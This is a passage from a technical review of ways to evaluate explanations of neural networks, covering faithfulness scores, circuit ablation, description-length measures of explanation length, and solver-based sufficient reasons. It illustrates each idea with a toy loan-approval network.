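max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

A low max-sensitivity is supposed to be good. If r allows one asset to change, the Shapley values for the same applicant have a max-sensitivity of about 0.71, because they all drop to zero without income. The gradient of the loan network's sum is (2, 1, 1) for everyone, so its max-sensitivity is 0, but any fixed list would get the same score, even an arbitrary one. The score is therefore useful only alongside a test of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should change sharply where the network does.

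### Models with a known answer

All these scores would be easier to judge if researchers knew the correct explanation in advance. *XAI-Units* argues that for most networks nobody does, so the scores give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another. It offers unit tests, a term from software engineering for small cases with a known correct answer. A researcher builds a model with a mechanism of their choosing, or plants a pattern in artificial data, and checks whether the explanation finds it. The simplest score is

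recovery = (planted features among the top k) / k,

where k is the number of planted features.

A network trained on data with a planted pattern may learn some other pattern that works equally well. Building the model by hand avoids this risk, but the model may be too simple to resemble a trained network. Knowing the rule also does not settle which attribution is correct, as the different lists for the loan network show. Known answers can be used to test faithfulness scores as well as explanations. Selbæk and Hammer cite earlier work in which several widely used scores gave incorrect values even for transparent models.

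### How far the scores disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a case in which three scores each rank a different explanation best. The model has four yes/no features and outputs 20 when all are present. Each explanation lists four attributions, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only its top two features.

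| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing single features lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, exactly as the explanation in the top row predicts. But features 1 and 2 have almost no effect on the score by themselves, so the same explanation has the worst sufficiency. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not peculiar.

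Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published faithfulness scores in a common form: a set of comparison inputs, a way of assessing the model's response to each, and a way of combining the assessments. They conclude that the scores measure different quantities. The word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims, and only the explanation's purpose can determine that. For example, the explanation "income" may mean that the applicant would have failed without it, or that it was enough for the applicant to succeed.

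Shanklin and colleagues use as their test case the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse, stating the "principal reasons". Official guidance requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but doesn't prescribe a single method for choosing them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed listing the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on one particular measure of faithfulness, and argue that the legal setting supports only some of the choices built into that measure. For the loan applicant who has only an income, the notice would list savings and a guarantor without stating that either one is enough.

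A constructed example proves only that scores can conflict. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do in networks that read scanned documents, using 13 explanation methods, eight datasets and four models. Several scores based on masking, including sufficiency and a relative of deletion, ranked the methods in much the same order. The sensitivity-n score correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Neither monotonicity nor a version of infidelity that uses random noise correlated with any other faithfulness score.

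This is more agreement than the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests. It reports an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular scores correlated weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one score often came last on another. Differences in data and models may explain some of the gap. Agreement between masking scores is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they could all be making the same mistake about masked inputs.

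Selbæk and Hammer tested six scores more directly by damaging explanations by known amounts and checking which scores reflected the damage. Infidelity failed when they permuted the explanation. This and the document results are a fair reason not to rely on infidelity alone.

### Checking the steps as well as the outputs

Comparing outputs cannot establish which steps a network takes, even if every possible input is tested. Suppose two larger networks both make the same eight decisions as the loan network. Network A has one internal unit that detects "income and savings" and another that detects "income and guarantor", and it approves if either is active. Network B has a unit that detects "savings or guarantor", and it approves if that unit is active and the applicant has income. The explanation "it looks for savings or a guarantor, then requires income" predicts every decision of both networks,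 but describes only B's steps.

Ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part inside a network and observing the output, can tell A and B apart. If a researcher switches off the "savings or guarantor" unit in B, the network refuses everyone, as the explanation predicts. With the "income and savings" unit in A switched off, the network still approves people with income and a guarantor, which is inconsistent with an explanation that has a single "savings or guarantor" step.

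In large networks, researchers often use ablation to test a proposed circuit, a small part of the network thought to carry out a specific piece of the computation. They keep the circuit, replace all other internal values, and measure how closely the output matches the original. The replacement can be zero, an average value, or a value from a run on another input. Ablation is masking applied to internal values instead of input features, and it has similar weaknesses.

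*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether such scores pick the right circuit. It took reference circuits for several tasks, swapped some of their components for others, and checked whether the altered circuits scored higher than the references. On a task called Greater-Than, with zeros as the replacement, the altered circuit scored higher in 26 of 30 comparisons when half the components were different, and in 20 of 30 when three quarters were. On another task, Docstring, the altered circuit scored higher in 23 of 30 comparisons after one swap, but in none when three quarters of the components were different. Imperfect reference circuits could explain some of these errors. However, some altered circuits scored higher even though they reproduced much less of the network's behaviour than the reference, which is hard to explain by flaws in the reference.

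Gauderis and colleagues ask for more than a good score for the circuit as a whole. They apply their tolerance to each component separately. If f is a component and f* is the version rebuilt from the explanation, the explanation is faithful when

d(f, f*) ≤ ε for every component f,

where d measures the difference between the two and ε is the tolerance. For network A, this means a correct description of each detector and of the unit that combines them. The user chooses d, including the inputs on which to compare f with f*. If these are only ordinary inputs, the explanation has to match what normally happens. If they include ablated states, it also has to predict what happens after an intervention.

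Rebuilding every component is guaranteed to recover the behaviour of the whole only when ε is zero, not in every case as they write. With a positive tolerance, small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next. The original loan network approves at a sum of 3 or more, so an explanation that puts the sum at 2.99 instead of 3 turns an approval into a refusal. Moving the threshold to 2.5 would leave all eight decisions the same and make any error below 0.5 harmless. A user therefore needs to check the final outputs too, or work out how errors spread.

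### A criterion for explaining a whole model

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test that regulators could apply to an entire model. The modeller divides the model into parts, makes a claim about what each part does, and gives evidence for it. Every place where parts combine also needs a claim and evidence, and the last claim must cover the whole path from inputs to output. They call a model with such a set of claims "inherently explainable". They present this as a sufficient condition only, so a model that fails the test might still be explainable in another way.

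In the loan network, income adds 2 to a sum, savings and a guarantor add 1 each, and the network approves when the sum reaches 3. This explanation easily meets the criterion, and the weights and the table of eight applicants are the evidence for it. The rule "approve if income" fails because it leaves out two of the three inputs. It would fail even if it were right about all of a lender's applicants, so in this respect the criterion is stricter than any agreement score.

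Merry and colleagues apply it to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. They explain its 12 predictors one by one, combine them in four groups such as demographics and treatment, and add a final claim about how the groups produce a risk estimate. A generative AI tool wrote the first draft, which they checked against the original publications.

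The criterion less clearly excludes models that ought to fail it. A regression with 10,000 features can be described by 10,000 true claims of the form "this feature adds this much", plus the true claim that the output is their sum. Merry and colleagues admit that this description satisfies their formal definition, but they reject it because it would not help most audiences understand anything. That is a judgement about readers, which the formal conditions do not include.

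One argument against finding a good way to divide up a dense network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, is based on the number of possible divisions. A network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, so there are 2³³⁶ possible subsets of connections, or about 10¹⁰¹. Nobody could search them all, but this does not prove that nobody can find a good division, since researchers rarely search blindly. For example, researchers found the Clock and Pizza procedures for modular addition in trained networks that nobody had designed to be readable.

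The criterion also allows any evidence that the intended audience considers adequate, including ablation and feature attributions. It ensures that a modeller makes a claim about every part of the model, but those claims are only as reliable as the tests used to support them.

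## Measuring how long an explanation is

A regression with 10,000 features passes Merry and colleagues' criterion because the criterion puts no limit on length. Setting a limit requires a measure of length that works for rules, attribution lists and descriptions of internal steps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists parsimony as one of the most common proxies for interpretability. A computer can calculate an explanation's length without the tests on people needed to establish whether they understand it.

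### Counting features, rules and questions

The easiest measure of length is a count, but it is often unclear what to count. Here are five descriptions of the loan network, some more informative than others.

| Description | Features named | Other things to count |
|---|---|---|
| "approve if income" | 1 | 1 condition |
| "approve if income and (savings or guarantor)" | 3 | 1 rule with 3 conditions, or 2 rules with 2 conditions each |
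| a decision tree that asks about income, then savings, then a guarantor | 3 | 3 levels of questions |
| Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 | 3 | 3 numbers |
| the table of all eight applicants | 3 | 8 rows |

The last four explanations all name three features, so counting features does not distinguish the rule from the full table. The other counts use different units, and levels of questions cannot be converted into rows of a table.

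Counts can mislead even within one format. Suppose a lender approves anyone who ticks at least ten of twenty boxes. That policy fits in one short sentence, but writing it only with rules of the form "approve if the applicant ticks all of these boxes" takes 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing ten boxes from twenty. Similarly, a decision tree with twenty levels may contain 20 questions or more than a million.

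Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a more general reason to distrust counts. It is not always clear what qualifies as one entity, and a count treats a complicated entity the same as a simple one. "Has savings" and "spends money like people who repaid their loans" are both single conditions, but the second omits most of the detail needed to apply it. Some measures therefore also assess how complex the features are, so a few high-level concepts score better than many small details.

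For attribution lists, one can use entropy, which measures how evenly a list spreads its scores. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, ignoring plus and minus signs, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is about 1.25 bits for the loan applicant's Shapley values and 1.5 bits for the gradient (2, 1, 1). The maximum for three features is about 1.58 bits, when all the shares are equal. Entropy is measured in bits, but it isn't the number of bits needed to write the list down. For example, a list that gives all the credit to one pixel out of a million has an entropy of 0, but specifying the pixel takes about 20 bits.

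### Bits for the explanation and bits for its errors

Description length measures explanations in every format in the same unit, bits. With n bits one can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so it takes 3 bits to pick out one of the eight applicants. The minimum description length principle, which dates from 1978, uses description length to choose between accounts of data. The best account gives the shortest total message, counting both the account and whatever else is needed to recover the data exactly.

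Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both know the inputs X, but only Alice knows the outputs Y. She sends Bob a hypothesis h, and then enough extra information for him to work out every output. This is a two-part code, and its length is

L(h) = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h).

Here α(h) is the probability Alice and Bob agreed in advance to assign to the hypothesis h, and p is the probability h assigns to the true outputs. The logarithms appear because the ideal code for a message with probability q uses −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8.

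Suppose Alice and Bob have a language with eight symbols: the three assets, "and", "or", "not", "everyone" and "no one". Each symbol takes 3 bits. "And" and "or" go before the two things they join, so no brackets are needed. The full rule becomes "and income or savings guarantor", which is five symbols or 15 bits. "Approve if income" becomes the single symbol "income", or 3 bits, but Alice then has to name its one exception, the applicant with income and nothing else.

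| What Alice sends | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve if income and (savings or guarantor) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| refuse everyone | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| the eight outputs, one bit each | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| approve if income | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The rule that anyone would call the right explanation comes last. With only eight cases, listing the outputs takes fewer bits than explaining them. The totals are also slightly too low, because they leave out the bits that tell Bob where the list of exceptions ends. If Alice puts a 1 before each exception and a 0 after the last, "approve if income" rises to 8 bits and ties with the list of outputs.

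The ranking changes when there are more inputs. Suppose the application form has twenty yes/no questions and the network still uses the same three. A full list of outputs now takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits. The language now needs 25 symbols, each taking 5 bits, so the full rule, which is five symbols long, takes 25 bits. "Approve if income" takes only 5, but it is wrong about one possible applicant in eight, or 131,072 of them. Naming these exceptions at 20 bits each takes more than 2.6 million bits. Even the most compact code that treats them as scattered at random needs about 570,000. A code that used their pattern (income, no savings, no guarantor) would amount to the full rule. The full rule's extra conditions, which added 12 bits and saved 3 in the small example, now add 20 bits and save hundreds of thousands.

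Explanations that give probabilities can be measured the same way. If Alice tells Bob that the network refuses everyone without income and approves three in four of the rest, the four applicants without income need no correction. Specifying the decisions for the other four takes 3·log₂(4/3) + log₂ 4, or about 3.2 bits. Alice also needs bits to send the number 3/4.

Gauderis and colleagues apply the two-part code to explanations by treating the model as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. The first part is the explanation's complexity, and the second is its lack of faithfulness. In ordinary statistics, one adds the two parts because nobody knows how much of the data is noise. A network's weights contain no such uncertainty, so Gauderis and colleagues can fix the tolerance for unfaithfulness first and minimise only the complexity. In the eight-applicant example, if the user accepts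 one mistake, the best explanation is "approve if income". If the user accepts none, it is the bare list of outputs, which contains no reasons.

The totals also depend on the language. If Alice and Bob replace "not", which none of these rules uses, with a symbol meaning "savings or guarantor", the full rule shrinks from 15 bits to 9. The shortest code depends on the choice of α, which Shaw and colleagues call potentially arbitrary.

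### The shortest possible program

One way to reduce this dependence is to let the language be any general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines it as

K(g) = min {|p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for all x},

where |p| is the length of program p in bits, and U is a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Rules, decision trees and weighted sums can all be written as programs, so K applies to all of them.

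The choice of machine matters less than one might expect. According to the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Kolmogorov discovered independently, any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ have a constant c such that, for every function g,

|K₁(g) − K₂(g)| ≤ c.

To prove this, we start with the shortest program for g on the first machine and put in front of it a program that makes the second machine simulate the first. The combined program computes g on the second machine, and its extra length is the length of the simulator, which is the same for every g. The same argument works in the other direction.

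The effect is an added constant, although Rao describes it as a "constant factor". It is negligible only when the function is complex. If the imitator takes 1,000 bits, the choice of machine can change the complexity of a billion-bit network by at most one part in a million, but it could easily reverse the order of two explanations that are 15 and 60 bits long.

It is easy to build a language that favours a particular explanation. For example, any general-purpose language can be changed so that the one-digit program "0" computes the loan rule and every other program is an old program with "1" added to the front. The new language is still universal. The shortest program for the loan rule is now 1 bit long, and the shortest program for any other function grows by at most 1 bit. The theorem guarantees least for explanations short enough for people to read. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge a similar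 limit on their results, because real models and datasets are finite.

There is also no general way to calculate K. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell which is which (the halting problem). Finding a shorter program lowers the known upper limit on K, but in general nobody can be sure that there isn't an even shorter one.

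Shaw and colleagues therefore also use a version that considers only programs that finish within set limits on steps and memory. A search through those programs is finite, although it may take far too long to carry out. As the limits rise, the bounded value falls towards K, up to a constant. A language as small as the one for the loan rules doesn't need these limits, because every rule in it gives an answer. The shortest exact rule in that language has five symbols, because it has to mention all three assets and needs two more symbols to join them.

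A short description may be hard to find even when the measure of length can be calculated. Shaw and colleagues devised a description-length objective for training networks and built by hand a simple network that solves an algorithmic task. This network scored as simple under the objective and worked well on new inputs, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find a similar one.

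Other researchers compress a network until its errors exceed a set tolerance. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, did this with language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their results concern how much information a model contains, not how long an explanation of it would be.

Rao equates a function's Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand it, but offers no evidence. On this view, a model is interpretable if its complexity is below a threshold that represents what a person can take in. Because there are a limited number of short programs, any threshold also limits how many models can have short faithful explanations. A counterexample to Rao's view is a lender's rule that approves applicant number n if the nth binary digit of π is 1. A short program computes this rule, but nobody could predict who will get a loan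 without running it.

### Wiring, parts and interpretation

Gauderis and colleagues propose a measure that tries to include the reader. They draw a model as a diagram in which boxes are the parts and wires carry values between them. The compositional description length is

L = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation),

where the sum runs over the parts. The wiring term is the number of bits needed to describe which part feeds which. The next term covers what each part computes, for example its weights. Together these two make up the representation complexity, which depends on the model and the chosen code. The last term is the interpretation complexity, the cost of relating what the parts do to concepts that the reader already has.

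In a worked example, each number takes 8 bits and each box or wire takes 16. With these sizes, one can compare the original loan unit with networks A and B from the previous section, which make the same eight decisions. Each unit has one weight per input and a threshold.

| Network | Boxes and wires | Numbers | Representation complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detects "income and savings" and "income and guarantor", approves if either is active | 10 | 9 | 10·16 + 9·8 = 232 bits |
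| B: detects "savings or guarantor", then requires income | 7 | 6 | 7·16 + 6·8 = 160 bits |
| original: one unit that compares 2·income + savings + guarantor with 3 | 5 | 4 | 5·16 + 4·8 = 112 bits |

The original unit is the shortest, but it may not be the easiest to explain. B's parts correspond to the everyday words "or" and "and", while a reader of the original unit has to work out what the weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3 imply.

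The parsimony criterion of Gauderis and colleagues covers this kind of trade. Replacing a model M by a version M′ with a lower representation complexity gives an equally short or shorter explanation if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

In words, the bits saved on wiring and parts must at least equal any increase in the difficulty of interpretation. Going from B to the single unit saves 48 bits, so it is worthwhile only if the weighted sum is at most 48 bits harder to interpret than "or" and "and". This criterion is a rearrangement of the definition. Applying it requires measuring the increase in difficulty, but the paper gives no procedure for doing so, and its authors accept that the increase is subjective and differs from reader to reader.

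A shorter diagram can also describe the wrong mechanism. B is 72 bits shorter than A, but it doesn't show how A works, because A contains no "savings or guarantor" unit. The strict definition of a permitted change (a "refinement") requires each part of the original to keep its function, which rules out replacing A with B. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues allow a looser form, which requires only that the whole model's output stay nearly the same. They acknowledge that the original parts then need not correspond to anything in the new diagram.

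They prove that L is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. They argue that a description of the parts and their arrangement determines the whole model, and that adding a description of the interpretation method determines the explanation. L is a useful target because an explanation of at most that length must exist. However, lowering L does not necessarily shorten the shortest explanation, so the parsimony criterion strictly applies only to L.

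There is also a trade-off within the representation complexity, because splitting a complicated part into simple ones makes each part less complex but adds connections between them. If the diagram grew exponentially, a reader could not follow it. Gauderis and colleagues expect its size to be manageable because of a result known as compositional sparsity. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be split into small functions that each depend on just a few variables, and the number of these functions grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Polynomial growth can still produce too many parts for a person to follow. If the number of parts grows with the square of the number of inputs, a model with 1,000 inputs could have a million parts.

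### Whether compression brings understanding

Description length matters for explanation only if shorter descriptions tend to be easier to understand. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, make the strongest form of this claim: "To understand is to compress." They design a network that represents each input by a combination of active internal dimensions. They argue that the shortest description of the data uses as few combinations as possible, and that each combination then stands for one recognisable class of data. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

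Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold the weaker view that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. It is necessary because data that nobody can compress has no regularities to understand. Their example of the zip file is meant to show that it isn't sufficient, and the loan network provides a smaller example. Its outputs, in the order of the original table, are 00000111. That string is perfectly accurate and 7 bits shorter than the rule, but an applicant who received it in a letter would learn nothing about why the lender had refused the loan.

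Connecting compression with understanding requires an assumption about how networks think, or at least which concepts they use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, provided it falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". People may need time, good explanations and aids to memory. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect a network's behaviour but which no one could translate into human terms.

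The principle is a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they do not argue that it is true, and they leave the definition of the complexity class and the meaning of "most" to later work. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the weak form, since researchers cannot explain a network to people if most of its concepts are beyond human understanding, but this dependence is not evidence that the principle is true.

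Gauderis, Ayonrinde and colleagues agree that a short description may be hard to read. They propose comonotonic coding, which gives shorter descriptions only to models that are at least as easy to interpret. Reducing the representation complexity then never increases the interpretation complexity, so the parsimony criterion always holds. Such a code might give short descriptions to models with few connections, few dimensions or a clear hierarchy, because one expects people to find these easier to interpret. The mathematical guarantee depends on the properties of the code, not on explanatory optimism being true.

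This is correct as mathematics, but it assumes that the code is comonotonic. To establish that, someone has to know which of two models people find easier to interpret, for every pair the code might compare. The choice of code also puts a judgement about readers into the representation complexity, the part of the measure that was supposed to be objective. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that anyone unwilling to believe in explanatory optimism treat it as a hope instead. A different kind of code keeps its worst-case guarantees even if the hope is mistaken. However, those guarantees concern the number of bits, so they don't help a reader who cannot understand the explanation.

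Standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader would find the lender who uses the digits of π perfectly transparent. Gauderis and colleagues concede that this reader is a poor model of people, and point to a newer measure, epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power could extract.

Apart from its proofs, their paper gives one worked calculation and cites earlier work in which compression produced readable parts. The calculation concerns a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. The classifier's representation complexity is 2,096 bits when its weights form a single block, and 1,824 when they are split into a shared part, an animal part and a colour part. The colour part still takes input from the shared part, which it doesn't need. Cutting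 that connection removes eight weights and one wire, and lowers the total to 1,744.

The final version looks the easiest to explain, since colour can be described without mentioning animals. But Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that its code is not comonotonic, so their guarantee does not apply. They only assert that separating the two tasks does not increase the interpretation complexity. This is plausible for an example designed to have two separate tasks, but they did not test this claim on readers or calculate the measure for a trained network.

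## Logical rules for one decision and for the whole network

The rule "income and (savings or guarantor)" is short and has no exceptions, but it is easy to find because the network has only one unit. For larger networks, researchers use a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of constraints or proves that none exist. A proof rules out exceptions among all the inputs it covers, including any that a test on a sample could miss.

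Solvers mostly explain one decision at a time. The explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. For a network f, an input x and a set of features S, the values of x on S are a sufficient reason when

f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whom a network diagnoses with flu. If the network would diagnose flu in anyone who is sneezing and has a headache, those two facts are a sufficient reason, and the patient's weight and age are unnecessary. The complete list of inputs is always sufficient, so researchers usually want a reason that would stop being sufficient if any fact were removed. They also call such a reason an abductive explanation.

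### Freeing one input at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is deletion. The user fixes every feature at its real value, then frees one and has a solver look for an input with a different output. If none exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the user fixes it again. The user repeats this for each remaining feature. Gomes and colleagues credit this method for neural networks to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019).

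Take the loan applicant with no assets, and free income first.

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Could the network approve? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | no savings, no guarantor | no, the sum is at most 2 | income stays free |
| savings | no guarantor | yes, with income and savings | "no savings" goes back |
| guarantor | no savings | yes, with income and a guarantor | "no guarantor" goes back |

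The reason is "no savings and no guarantor". If the user frees savings first and then the guarantor, the sum still cannot exceed 2 without income, so both stay free and the reason is "no income". Neither reason contains anything unnecessary, but the first is twice as long as the second, so a reason with nothing to remove may not be the shortest or the only one.

The difference in length can be much larger. Suppose a lender requires income and any one of nineteen other assets. For an applicant with none of these, deletion lists all nineteen assets as missing if the user frees income first. Otherwise it gives only "no income".

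Overturning one sufficient reason for a refusal may not be enough to get approval. An applicant with no assets who is told "no savings and no guarantor" may save some money, reapply, and be refused again for lack of income. To get the loan, the applicant has to overturn every sufficient reason for the refusal, which here takes income and either savings or a guarantor. The solver can help with this, because whenever it finds that the output could change, it produces a counterexample, an input that changes the output, such as "income and savings" in the table. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) keeps these inputs as counterfactual explanations, which take no extra computation.

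For the applicant who has only an income, the only reason from which no condition can be removed is "no savings and no guarantor". The same applicant's Shapley values were all 0 with "no" as the baseline.

### From reasons to a complete rule

The network approves applicants who have income and savings, income and a guarantor, or all three. The reason for the first group is "income and savings", and the reason for the second is "income and guarantor". Both reasons apply to the third group. Joining the two reasons with "or" gives the network's whole rule, "(income and savings) or (income and guarantor)".

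This works for any network with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. Every approved applicant satisfies at least one reason for approval. No refused applicant satisfies one, because satisfying a reason guarantees approval.

The joined rule can be longer than necessary. In the eight-symbol language from the previous section, it takes 21 bits, while the version that mentions income once takes 15. The rule also describes only the network's behaviour. Networks A and B, which make the same decisions by different steps, have the same sufficient reasons.

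### How a solver handles a network

A solver needs the network in the form of constraints. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Gomes and colleagues then describe the unit's output y by

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), y ≤ u·a,

where a is a switch that can only be 0 or 1. When a = 1 the constraints reduce to y = z, and when a = 0 they force y to be 0. The user adds the fixed input values, the allowed range of each freed feature, and the condition that the network gives a different output. If these constraints have no solution, the fixed values are a sufficient reason.

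A network with 100 such units has 100 switches and up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of settings. Solvers can eliminate many combinations at once, but the time they need can still rise steeply as the network grows.

Gomes and colleagues save time by first working out a range for each unit. With savings and guarantor fixed at 0 and income anywhere from 0 to 1, the loan network's sum lies between 0 and 2. The sum cannot reach 3, so the solver is not needed.

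In networks with more layers, the calculated ranges are often too wide. In one of their examples, one unit computes p + q, another computes max(0, p − q), and the output adds the two. Here p lies between 0 and 0.7, and q between 0.2 and 0.5. The units can reach 1.2 and 0.5, so the calculated maximum for the output is 1.7. But the first unit reaches its maximum only when q = 0.5 and the second only when q = 0.2, so the true maximum is 1.4. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the solver still has to run. The ranges can still help by showing that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, which removes its switch.

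They tested this on 14 networks with 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 units. The largest speedup was on a network with six layers of 12 units that recognises digits from 64 pixels, where the average time per explanation fell from about 19 seconds to 2. For digits with 784 pixels and six layers of 8 units, it fell from about 7.6 minutes to 2.1. On eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones, the new method was slower than the old one. Both methods find the same explanations, so the new one doesn't make them shorter.

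### Why the shortest reason is hard to find

Deletion needs only one check per feature, but finding the shortest reason can require far more, since 784 pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) credit Barceló and colleagues (2020) with showing that this problem is intractable for networks with yes/no inputs, and extend the result to any discrete or continuous inputs.

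They show that the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which experts believe is harder than the better-known class NP. A correct answer to a problem in NP is easy to check, even if it is hard to find. Here checking is also hard, because it requires showing that no values of the freed features change the output.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding a reason guaranteed to be within a factor slightly below √n of the shortest is as hard as finding the shortest. Here n is the number of features, so √n is 28 for 784 pixels. A quick method may still find short reasons for ordinary networks, but no such method is guaranteed to do so for every network.

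### Proofs for image networks

VeriX, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs deletion on image networks. It measures how much the network's confidence changes when each pixel changes, then starts by freeing the pixels that change it least. In the loan network, income changes the sum by 2, while savings and the guarantor each change it by 1. The same rule therefore frees savings and the guarantor first and finds the shorter reason, "no income".

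VeriX also lets each freed pixel change by at most ε. Wu and colleagues set ε to 5% for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. They compared VeriX with LIME and Anchors, which looks for parts of the input that almost always determine the output but does not prove that they do.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
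| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

The better order shortens the explanations of digits by more than a third, to 181 pixels, but that is still 23% of the image. Many of these pixels are blank, because the network also relies on the absence of ink. For example, recognising a 2 may depend on certain pixels on the left and in the middle being blank, since ink there could make the digit a 0 or a 3.

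Wu and colleagues also pasted the parts selected by Anchors onto other images. Over 1,000 such pastes per image, the network's output stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs. They contrast this with the 100% that VeriX guarantees, but the comparison is uneven because replacing a whole background is a much bigger change than 5% per pixel, and VeriX offers no guarantee against it.

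The length of a reason depends heavily on ε. For one image of a 0, no change of up to 1% per pixel could alter the output, so the reason was empty. Larger values of ε make more pixels necessary. The length also depends on the solver. If the solver cannot determine whether a pixel matters, VeriX keeps the pixel, so the reason remains true but may be longer than necessary. With a faster solver that more often fails to reach an answer, the average length of a reason for digit images rose from 181 pixels to 331.

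VeriX+, which *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents as an improvement in both size and speed, is the successor to VeriX.

### Deeper networks and longer formulas

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, explain larger networks by using whether each ReLU unit is on or off for the input being explained. Their method can have the solver try that state first, or fix the unit in that state so that the solver never considers the other. To remain correct for the original network, the explanation must include the condition that each fixed unit stays in its state.

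The image networks tested had up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units, and each explanation had a time limit of 10 or 15 minutes. An earlier method that uses the plain encoding never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four layers, even though these have only 13 inputs. The new method was also usually faster than VeriX, especially on images. Fixing every unit sometimes made the solver run out of time on deep image networks. The most reliable version did not fix the units that switch when a small change to the input alters the output.

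Their explanations can be more general than sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least €50,000. For an applicant with an income of €40,000 and savings of €20,000, deletion has to keep both amounts, because neither reaches €50,000 alone. The resulting reason covers only people with exactly the same amounts. A formula that relates features, such as "income + savings ≥ 50,000", covers every approved applicant.

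That formula is short, but formulas for real networks can be very long. Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may take up megabytes, while VeriX's take kilobytes. A network for 784-pixel digits with 14 hidden layers of 50 units has about 73,000 weights, which fit into 300 kilobytes at the usual four bytes each. An explanation of several megabytes would be larger than that network.

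They reply that a computer can turn the formula into a picture within seconds, for example by showing how far the pixels can darken without changing the digit. This may well be useful, but such a picture shows only one of the inputs that the formula covers, so a reader still cannot take in the whole explanation.

### Inputs that never occur

Earlier logical explanations guaranteed that a reason held for every possible input. Wu and colleagues object that this can make the reason longer, because it must also cover inputs that no one will ever see.

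On the earlier form, applicants tick the payslip box exactly when they have an income. Suppose the network now requires income, a payslip, and either savings or a guarantor. For an approved applicant with savings and no guarantor, the sufficient reason is "income, payslip and savings". Among real applicants, "income and savings" would be enough. The sufficient reason includes the payslip only to exclude people who have an income and no payslip, and no such people exist.

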